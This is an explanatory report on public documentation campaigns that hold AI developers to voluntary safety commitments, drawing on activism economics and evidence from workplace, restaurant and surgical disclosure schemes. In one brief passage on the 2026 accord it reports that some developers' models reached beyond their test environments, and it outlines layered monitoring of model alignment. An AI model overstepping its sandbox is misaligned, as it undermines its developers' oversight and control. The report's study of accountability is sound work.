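# Public documentation campaigns as a way to hold AI developers accountable

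## What these campaigns are and what would count as success

A documentation campaign is an organised effort to change a company's conduct by publishing a checkable record of what the company has said, promised or done. Labour and environmental groups used the method on clothing brands and chemical plants long before anyone used it on AI companies. In AI, the campaigners are mostly small non-profits, university researchers, journalists and current or former employees. They target the few companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

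Campaigners have no right to inspect a company, so they rely on what it publishes and what insiders pass on. They hope that embarrassment or pressure from customers, investors or regulators will lead the company to change its behavior. Much of their material is voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep.

It is hard to judge whether a campaign worked. A company can respond by publishing a new document without changing what it does. Campaigners may also take credit for a change the company was already planning.

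### Four tools

An open letter is a public statement with named signatories that asks a company or a government for something. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published one asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. An open letter leaves a record of what was demanded, when and by whom, but someone else has to find out what the companies did next.

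A commitment tracker is a public, updated list of a company's promises, with any available evidence that the company kept each one. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, built the Seoul Tracker to show which AI companies had published the safety policies they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A tracker measures a company only against promises it has already made, which makes the tracker awkward to argue with. Because the list is updated, readers can also see how long a promise has been overdue.

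A scorecard is a published rating of several companies against the same outside standard, a set of criteria called indicators. For example, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives AI companies letter grades. The raters choose the criteria, and a company can always object that they chose badly. But readers can compare rival companies with each other and, if the raters keep the criteria stable, compare one year with the next.

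A document archive is a public collection of a company's internal papers, letters, emails and past statements. The OpenAI Files, which the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project put online in June 2025, gather material on OpenAI's governance and leadership. An archive can be effective even if its publishers make no specific demand, because it gives reporters, legislators' staff and lawyers original documents to quote. Its effects may therefore appear years later in other people's work.

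### What there is to document

Developers publish a model card or system card with a new model, describing its abilities, limits and safety tests. Many also publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both kinds of document contain only what the company chose to include, so a campaigner can learn more by comparing them with the company's earlier promises. AI companies have made three main sets of promises at the invitation of governments.

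The first dates from July 2023. The Biden administration's announcement, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, lists seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promised to:

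- attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), with outside experts taking part
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- guard unreleased model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
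- prioritise research on harms to society such as bias
- build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. The sixth is the most useful to a campaigner because it requires a public report with every significant new release, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. An outsider can check whether the report exists and covers those topics. The promise to support research on society's greatest challenges, however, is so broad that it is hard to imagine a large AI company failing to keep it.

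The scope clause is also ambiguous, and a checker has to choose a reading before scoring any company. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, almost every major release since then is covered. If the frontier moves with time, a company whose new model is only second best doesn't have to publish a report.

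The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House described them as a first step towards binding obligations. The text sets no penalty for breaking the commitments. Some of them involve third-party oversight, but Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day that there was no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

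The second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which the British and South Korean governments hosted. AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

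Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris that February. The Seoul text is unusually specific about what belongs in a framework. A company has to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, describe the safeguards that will keep risk below them, and state what it will do if a model crosses one. In the extreme case, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under a note at the end, it should be possible to assess whether anyone has breached a threshold.

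The signatories also allowed themselves to change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons, and to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Here too the text has no penalty, but it sets a date and requires a document, so a tracker could easily follow it.

The third set is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI in general. President Trump signed the accord with six executives. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. No executive from Amazon or Microsoft, which had joined both earlier sets, is on the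 list.

The Accord has four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend) during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

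This set of commitments carries no penalty either. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. The phrase "morally binding" was Trump's. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, a reference that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called vague.

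On 3 December 2026, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed deadlines for the accord, which a Semafor report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called "nonbinding". According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Musk's company appears in the December list as SpaceX.

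These deadlines are less useful to a tracker than they seem. As Stan noted, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet the December date by signing a contract. Only the roadmap has to be announced. Mascellino's description of the four layers says the auditors report to the board committee and doesn't mention publication. The 2023 and 2024 commitments gave campaigners documents to read, but a company could honour the Accord in full and leave them with very little, even though good independent audits would reveal far more about its conduct than a model card does.

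### The outcome ladder

"The campaign worked" can mean at least four things. They are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single demand, here that outsiders should test a model before its release.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People outside the company notice the issue | Newspapers ask why nobody independent has tested the model |
| Disclosure | The company publishes something it had kept to itself | The system card names the outside testers and the access they had |
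| Written policy | The company changes its rules or makes a new promise | Its safety framework now requires outside testing before release |
| Practice | People at the company do something differently | Testers receive the next model in time for their findings to affect the release |

A testing agreement made at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 shows the gap between the last two levels. Four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeated the finding the following month. A count of successes would therefore have been four in November and at most one in April. The companies that were late in April may have given access afterwards,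 but nobody could have known from the agreement alone which companies would be late.

The levels do not have to come in order. A company can improve its testing without publishing anything, or publish less while its practice stays the same. Levels further down the table are also harder to observe. Anyone can count news stories or download a safety framework, but usually only people inside the company know whether engineers delayed a launch because of a test result. Studies of these campaigns therefore tend to measure disclosure and written policy, and their results should not be treated as evidence about practice. Disclosure still has some value of its own, because outsiders need it to check anything further down the table.

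### What would have happened anyway

Even when a company makes a real change in practice that campaigners asked for, the campaign may not have caused it. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the campaign (the counterfactual), so researchers have to estimate it from other evidence.

A group that had long demanded independent audits would have trouble proving that it brought about the 2026 Accord, because any of several other causes might have been enough. Mascellino connected the clause on hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Duball pointed to developers' own calls, above all Amodei's, to slow development, and described the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes. Legislation also makes credit hard to assign. Since January 2026 a California law has required the largest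 developers to publish safety frameworks, so a framework that appears now may have nothing to do with a campaign's scorecard.

Researchers have used four kinds of study on questions like this, and they deal with the counterfactual unequally well.

**Comparison with unnamed firms** handles it best. An audit or rating identifies some companies (the named companies) and leaves out comparable ones, and researchers measure both groups before and after publication. The estimated effect is the change among the named companies minus the change among the others:

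effect = (named after − named before) − (unnamed after − unnamed before)

In an invented example, the named companies' error rate falls from 30% to 10% while the unnamed companies' falls from 28% to 20%. The campaign's estimated effect is a drop of 12 percentage points, because the other 8 would probably have come anyway. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is doubtful. Auditors may pick the worst performers, which have the most room to improve. Unnamed companies may also see the coverage and fix their products before anyone names them, which would make the estimate too small. Even the Seoul list has only twenty companies, so one company's decision can change the result.

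**Repeated measurement** means applying the same indicators to the same companies every year. It can show that something changed and roughly when. It is weaker evidence of why, because a scorecard that grades every leading company leaves no ungraded ones for comparison, so readers can't distinguish an effect of the grades from a general improvement across the industry. Gains concentrated on the indicators that raters had just criticised would be more persuasive evidence that the grades had an effect, though revising the criteria between editions weakens even that evidence.

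**One-off compliance checks**, such as researchers' scores for companies on the 2023 White House commitments, measure how much of a promise a company can be shown to have kept as of a particular date. They don't compare this with what the company did before the promise, so a company may have earned a high score for things it would have done anyway. A low score is more informative, because if a company promised a report and published none, neither the promise nor the publicity around it had been enough to get the report published by that date.

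**Case histories** reconstruct what happened around a single letter, leak or archive. They come last because people mostly write them about campaigns that seem to have succeeded, and because it is easy to mistake a sequence of events for cause and effect. On the day the Accord was signed, as Duball recounted, the New York Times reported from internal company emails that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security. A historian who knew only the month could easily conclude that the article caused the pact, although they happened within hours of each other. Still, a single case history can be worth more than a weak comparison if it contains evidence that no table of scores does, such as an executive's own account of why the company reversed itself, or an email from the week it decided to.

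## Why publicity might or might not move a company

Economists study this kind of pressure under the name private politics. Baron (2003), in *Private Politics*, used the term for conflicts that people try to settle without relying on the law or the government. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, then modelled a campaign as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The activist attaches a cost to a practice and offers to lift it. The offer has three parts: a demand, a reward (r) if the company agrees, and a harm (h) if it refuses. The company gives in if

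profit after conceding + r ≥ profit from carrying on − h

The company ends up worse off than if the activist had never turned up, and Baron and Diermeier compare the arrangement to extortion.

In practice the offer is mostly a threat, because an activist's praise rarely brings a company many customers. A company concedes to end the harm the activist is doing to it, so it has to believe that the activist will stop. Documentation campaigns can't easily promise that, because they can't unpublish an archive the way a group can call off a protest. At most, a campaign that tracks a company's promises can mark one as kept.

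A campaign can harm a company indirectly, through the businesses that sell its products. When the Rainforest Action Network wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests, it pressured retailers, which had brands to protect. Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's agreed to stop selling old-growth products, and Boise Cascade gave in when it faced losing part of its market. Lowe's had agreed before the group ran any advertisements. A threat can therefore work without producing publicity for researchers to find later.

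### Who can impose the cost

Employees are probably the audience AI companies have the most reason not to annoy. Experienced researchers are scarce, and they can resign, turn down job offers or organise. They also know enough about the company to judge whether an accusation is plausible. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes staff at the two companies urging limits on military AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

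Baron and Diermeier expect companies that sell to the public to be easier to harm than companies that sell to industry, and AI developers sell to both. Individual customers can cancel their subscriptions, but millions have to do so before it matters. A large business or government agency could do far more by making outside safety testing a condition of its contract, much as the retailers did with timber.

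Investors can sell their shares or demand a higher return, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. They have recently become easier to reach, since Anthropic is now publicly traded. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion. It is less clear whether investors would favour restraint. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped when it announced the training delay on 30 November. One share-price move is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that investors always punish restraint.

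Legislators can do a company the most damage, but they are also the slowest to act. They can call executives to hearings and turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. More than a thousand AI insiders signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for a way to slow development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* identifies the US government as the petition's real audience. But a large company may not fear a law much, because it would bind the company's rivals too. Some critics suspect that big AI companies want rules because smaller competitors would struggle to meet them.

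### What a threat is worth

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much a campaign could hope to get. A company complies if

cost of complying < a × b × L

where a is the chance that an audience notices the campaign, b is the chance that it believes what it reads, and L is what the company loses if the audience does both. Baron and Diermeier make a similar adjustment in a footnote, where they multiply the harm by the probability that the activist can raise the money to carry it out.

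If a is 0.2, b is 0.5 and L is $40 million, the threat is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $40 million, or $4 million. That is enough to get a safety report that costs $1 million to produce, but far too little to get a delay that costs $500 million.

Better publicity won't close that gap, because the company would still stand to lose only $40 million if everyone noticed the campaign and believed it. With a and b at their original values, the delay would be cheaper only if L exceeded $5 billion. Campaigners who want a delay therefore need either a different audience that can impose a much bigger loss or a way to make the delay cheaper.

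The company can also choose how to comply. If a published policy would satisfy the audience as well as a change in engineering practice, a company that cares only about cost will publish the policy, because it is cheaper. This is a reason to expect campaigns to produce more disclosure and written policy than changes in practice, even when publicity is a real threat to the company.

A company can also fight back. In Baron and Diermeier's fuller model, it decides how much to spend on resisting, for example by giving the public its own account, and the campaign's chance of success falls as that spending rises. Companies can respond differently to similar demands. When the Rainforest Action Network campaigned against banks that financed environmentally damaging projects, Citigroup held out for three years, JP Morgan Chase held out for one, and Bank of America conceded immediately. In the formula,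 resistance mostly lowers b, which also depends on the accuser's record for accuracy.

Some experimental evidence suggests that bigger threats get bigger concessions. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* describes an online experiment in which companies could avoid a confrontational activist by working with a cooperative one. The more harm the confrontational activist could do, the more the companies offered the cooperative one. However, participants in an online game are very different from the board of an AI company. The formula also treats the company as a single calculating decision-maker, when some of its managers may already want the change and need only an argument to use on their colleagues.

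### When moving alone is the problem

So far the cost of complying has been a fixed number, but the cost of slowing down depends on what competitors do. In this invented example, companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. The payoffs are in millions of dollars, relative to the outcome if both race.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A: +200, B: +200 | A: −500, B: +400 |
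| **A races** | A: +400, B: −500 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Both companies would rather slow down together (+200) than race each other (0). But A does better by racing whatever B does. If B slows, A gets 400 instead of 200, and if B races, A breaks even instead of losing 500. B faces the same choice, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Many people in the industry say that competition prevents any one laboratory from slowing down alone. The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" made this argument, citing "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. In the model, once the market is large enough,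 companies race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

A $4 million threat would not change either company's choice in this table, but a much larger one would. Suppose a campaign could cost any company that races $300 million. If B slows, A gets $200 million by slowing and $100 million by racing, so it slows. If B races, A loses $500 million by slowing and $300 million by racing, so it races. Each company now wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation holds as long as each side trusts the other to cooperate. Any penalty between $200 million and $500 million has that effect here, and above $500 million each company slows down whatever its rival does.

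Fear of disaster can deter in the same way as a penalty. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two sides that can each build a superintelligent AI or pause. If one side pauses and the other builds, the builder gains W if its AI is controllable and loses D if it isn't. Pausing is then the better choice whenever the probability of disaster is above W ÷ (W + D), which is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. On these assumptions, an agreement to pause would hold without punishment, and the hard part is for each side to check that the other has paused.

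Publicity may be more useful for helping companies act together than as a threat. The Google and OpenAI staff accused officials of playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". AI Lab Watch, a website that records AI companies' commitments, recommends conditional promises for cases where acting alone would hurt a company and achieve little. The company would promise to act once it had assurance that the other leading companies would too, and would explain what assurance it would accept. Campaigners could ask each company for such a promise, which it could make alone without giving up much, and a public record would show each company which others had made it.

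Baron and Diermeier describe how Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, conceded to the Rainforest Action Network and then offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the next two targets, to urge them to do the same. The group accepted his offer. A company has less to lose by conceding first if it expects its competitors to face the same demand soon.

The obvious objection is that companies do sometimes act alone. As the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky said of the petition's signatories, "They could just stop." Anthropic partly did so in November, when it announced that it was delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than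 a few months apart. So the −500 in the table can't be right for every company and every delay. But Amodei still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", and six weeks is much easier to absorb than an open-ended pause.

### Reading silence

A company facing a campaign can also say nothing. According to a well-known argument in economics, silence shouldn't help it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of the argument in 1981. As Harbaugh and To (2005) summarise it, a sender has to disclose even mediocre or bad news, because otherwise people will assume the news is worse.

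Suppose safety results run from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and every company knows its own. If nobody publishes, the public assumes that a silent company has the average result, 5.5. Companies with 6 or more then gain by publishing. The remaining companies average 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish as well. The average falls to 2, so the company with 3 publishes, and then the one with 2 does. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the worst company silent. It has nothing to gain by publishing, but the public can infer its result from its silence.

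For this to work, companies must be able to prove their results at no cost, and the audience must know that the results exist, notice that they are missing and draw the right conclusion. People often fail to draw that conclusion. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment using a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback. A regularly updated tracker could supply some of that feedback.

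Corporate disclosures don't look much like unravelling either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors in their securities disclosures. In 1,049 cases, the company had not previously disclosed that type of risk, and it did so afterwards in only 99 (9%).

The argument also fails when disclosure has drawbacks, because a silent company may have a decent result that isn't good enough to outweigh them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that publishing details of internal security and monitoring could create security problems. It adds that developers may be reluctant to release test results that suggest their safeguards are weak. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these motives explains a company's silence.

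Competition may also discourage a company from disclosing dangers. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability. If it warns the public, defenders can fix the affected systems, but a rival may also infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own work. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Silence among laboratories that have found a danger is therefore partly a sign of technical success. Ding also finds that, up to a point, raising the reward for warnings produces more of them but makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Praise from campaigners may act as such a reward.

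### The incentive to promise less

A tracker that records only promises gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. Suppose again that a publicly broken promise costs a company $4 million, and that each promise has a 25% chance of ending that way. Each promise then carries an expected loss of $1 million. A company that makes ten promises has an expected loss of $10 million, while a company that runs its laboratory identically but makes no promises has an expected loss of zero. Vague promises are nearly as safe as none, because it is hard to catch a company breaking them.

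In Baron and Diermeier's model, activists do best against companies that are likely to give in, so they campaign more aggressively against cooperative companies and demand more of those with better practices. The Rainforest Action Network chose Ford over General Motors for its climate campaign, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford's chairman was thought to be sympathetic, and the company had pledged to raise the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25% and then backed out. Ford also had a more prominent brand and the worst overall fuel economy of the American carmakers, so its pledge was only part of the reason. But a rival could reasonably have concluded that it was safer to pledge nothing. AI companies have withdrawn pledges too, though a withdrawal alone doesn't prove that the company was trying to avoid being targeted.

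The best reply is for scorecards to count a missing promise as a failure too. If the audience takes notice, promising nothing will also hurt a company. In the example, a penalty of more than $1 million for each missing promise would make it cheaper to promise than to stay silent, as long as the promise cost little to keep. AI Lab Watch has already listed worthwhile commitments that no laboratory had made.

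In a similar way, outsiders can catch companies that quietly weaken their commitments. The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower logs edits to companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones, and *Silent Revision* (2026) measures how often developers change their safety frameworks without disclosing it. Not every unannounced change is an attempt to hide something, since whoever writes the list of changes may include only the intended ones.

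Campaigners who mark a company down for not disclosing something lose the tracker's advantage of holding the company only to its own words. The company may also have a good security reason for withholding the information. Raters could handle some of those cases by giving credit when a company shows the sensitive evidence to a trusted outside party and publicly names that party.

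## What natural experiments in other industries found

Nobody has run an experiment that randomly exposes some AI companies to bad publicity, so the best evidence on whether publicity changes what companies do comes from other industries. Much of it comes from natural experiments, in which a rule or an accident of timing exposes some companies to publicity but not similar ones. The results are mixed. Press releases about dangerous workplaces seem to have made nearby workplaces safer, but publishing heart surgery results led hospitals to operate on fewer of the sickest patients.

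### Workplaces near a shamed employer

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers that break safety rules. In 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection reached a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, called this "regulation by shaming".

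Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure the policy's effect through a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of an arbitrary line. An employer with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the larger fine. OSHA also kept the cutoff secret, so employers couldn't aim for a fine just below it. Johnson looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at other nearby workplaces in the same sector.

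The regional offices followed the rule loosely. According to the paper's appendix, in which Johnson gives the detailed estimates, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Within 5 km of an employer just over the line, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit than they did near an employer just under it. To get the effect of an actual press release, Johnson scales this up:

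0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

This is a 73% drop from the average of 2.3 violations. The estimate draws on 9,761 inspections but is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations. Within a wider radius of 50 km, violations fell by 0.66, or 30%.

The study's most quoted claim is that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections would have. *Regulation by Shaming*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, explains the calculation. In the three years after a press release, OSHA makes about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 50 km, and these find about 30% fewer violations. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. A press release is therefore equivalent to about 311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 = 194 inspections, using these rounded inputs. The calculation ignores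 any effect an ordinary inspection has on neighbouring workplaces, and Johnson gave a conservative estimate of 40 or more in a 2017 draft. Press releases were clearly an efficient way to improve compliance, but the exact number is unreliable.

The improvement seems to have been real, since nearby workplaces also had fewer accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection. Employers also committed fewer violations of safety rules that the newspaper hadn't mentioned.

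However, the effect depended heavily on union strength. A press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection within 10 km where unions were strong, but the estimate was almost exactly zero where they were weak. Johnson concludes that employers improved safety to avoid costly reactions from their workers, who could use the news to demand better conditions or higher pay. Places with strong unions may differ in other ways too, but a second measure of union strength gave the same pattern.

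There is less evidence that the press releases reformed the employers they named. Later inspections of those employers found 1.40 fewer violations. When Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident, which publicity might affect, the estimate shrank to 0.64 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But that smaller sample had only 254 inspections, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. A campaigner who judges a campaign only by how its target responds may miss its effect on other employers.

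Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before Michaels, told Safety+Health that too many things affect workplace safety for anyone to credit improvements to a press release, and that he doubted the effect would last. The cutoff design largely deals with the first objection, because other influences should be about the same on both sides of the line. The estimated effect on neighbours was about as large in the third year as in the first six months, which is evidence against the second.

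### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had scored the county's restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), studied 13,544 restaurants, using differences in when cities within the county adopted the rule. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants with an A took in 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. The raw average score rose much further, from about 75 to 90, so a before-and-after comparison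 would have greatly overstated the cards' effect.

In cities that had not yet adopted the rule, restaurants received a grade card but could choose whether to display it. They improved almost as much as restaurants that had to display theirs. Unravelling may explain this, since customers would take a hidden grade for a bad one. Jin and Leslie point out that the owners may simply have expected display to become compulsory.

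In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader identified debates about adopting restaurant grades elsewhere, and the hospital finding came up in 61% of them. But when they extended the hospital records back to 1983, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state a few years before the grades arrived, and that illness was already falling steeply by the time they did. They then applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had never changed their grading rules and found the same "effect".

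Jin and Leslie (2019), replying under the same title, agreed that the decline in Los Angeles was insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in the surrounding counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, made the stronger argument. They found it implausible that the effect had spread across ten counties and 55,000 square miles. The drop also appeared within the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have graded most of the county's 20,000 restaurants. They traced the outbreak mainly to a single egg ranch and its end to reforms in egg production.

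Losing the hospital result also weakens the finding about inspection scores, because Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out the possibility that inspectors simply became more lenient once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. The Transparency Policy Project cites some evidence that inspectors did become more lenient over time, along with research that found grade inflation in San Diego. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue figures, and had no evidence against either.

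Later evidence from New York City offers some support for grades. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that, after the city introduced them, its salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. However, the same kind of comparison, between one place and the rest of its state, went wrong in Los Angeles.

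### Bad marks, good marks and avoided patients

Companies also respond to ratings aimed at investors. In *How firms respond to being rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel studied corporate environmental ratings. They expected companies with poor ratings to respond most, particularly where improvement was cheap or the company had more to gain from it. According to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, companies with poor ratings did tend to cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none. The article also describes later work by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley, who found that rated companies cut emissions further when their peers were also rated, and that unrated companies could respond as well. This evidence is weaker than Johnson's because raters don't assign poor ratings at random.

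A favorable rating can lead a company to do less of what earned it. In the early 1990s, the rating agency KLD labelled companies generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity, hoping that the others would catch up. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that companies without the label didn't respond, while those with it cut their giving by about a quarter, from just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%. They suspect that managers didn't want shareholders to think they were careless with money. A top grade for caution could similarly embarrass an AI company whose investors mainly want speed.

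The surgeons' report cards failed for a different reason. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing how patients fared after coronary bypass operations. The easiest way for a surgeon to get better results is to choose healthier patients. If a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 2% risk of dying and 10 with a 20% risk, the expected death rate is 3.8%. Turning away the ten riskiest patients lowers it to 2%, although the surgery is no better. Publishers can adjust the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons still gain by avoiding patients with risks that they can see but the adjustment doesn't capture.

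In *Is more information better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested this using national records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Hospitals in the two states performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover. The cards did some good, since more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. Overall, though, patients used more medical resources and had worse health, especially the sicker ones, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

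### Targets that disappeared

Companies have little reason to game a measure that nobody checks. Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, checked the outcomes of 1,041 companies' targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They found that 633 companies had met their targets and 88 had missed them, but they could find no outcome for the other 320, or 31%. When 2020 came, for example, Finnair's financial statements no longer included its old target and had new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

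The press covered only three of the 88 failures, all at companies that had already admitted failure in their sustainability reports, and none of the 320 disappearances. Lu and colleagues found no significant stock market reaction to missed targets, and no significant damage to companies' environmental scores or the tone of their press coverage. The version published in *Nature Climate Change* (Lu 2025) also reports that announcing the targets had significantly improved both.

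The study is better evidence that nobody notices broken promises unless someone has the job of looking for them. It doesn't show that companies don't mind being shamed, because hardly anyone had shamed these ones, so a was close to zero in the earlier a × b × L formula. Investors can't punish a failure they haven't heard about, so the flat share prices don't show how they would react if a tracker told them.

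Without a tracker, these companies got credit for promising and lost almost nothing by failing, which rewards promises that a company doesn't mean to keep. This complicates the worry that trackers encourage companies to promise less. Lu and colleagues recommend organisations that monitor targets, especially those that disappear, and fixed dates for announcing results, like those for earnings reports.

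### What separated success from failure

| Case | Simple measure? | Audience able to act? | Regulator in the background? | Hard to game? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace press releases | Yes | Workers, where unions were strong | Yes | Mostly | Fewer violations and injuries nearby |
| Restaurant grades | Yes | Diners | Yes | Partly | Higher scores, uncertain effect on health |
| Environmental ratings | Partly | Investors | Partly | Partly | Larger emissions cuts after poor ratings |
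| Surgeons' report cards | Yes | Patients and hospitals | Yes | No | Worse health for sicker patients |
| 2020 emissions targets | Yes | Investors, but few heard | Mostly no | No | Little press or market reaction |

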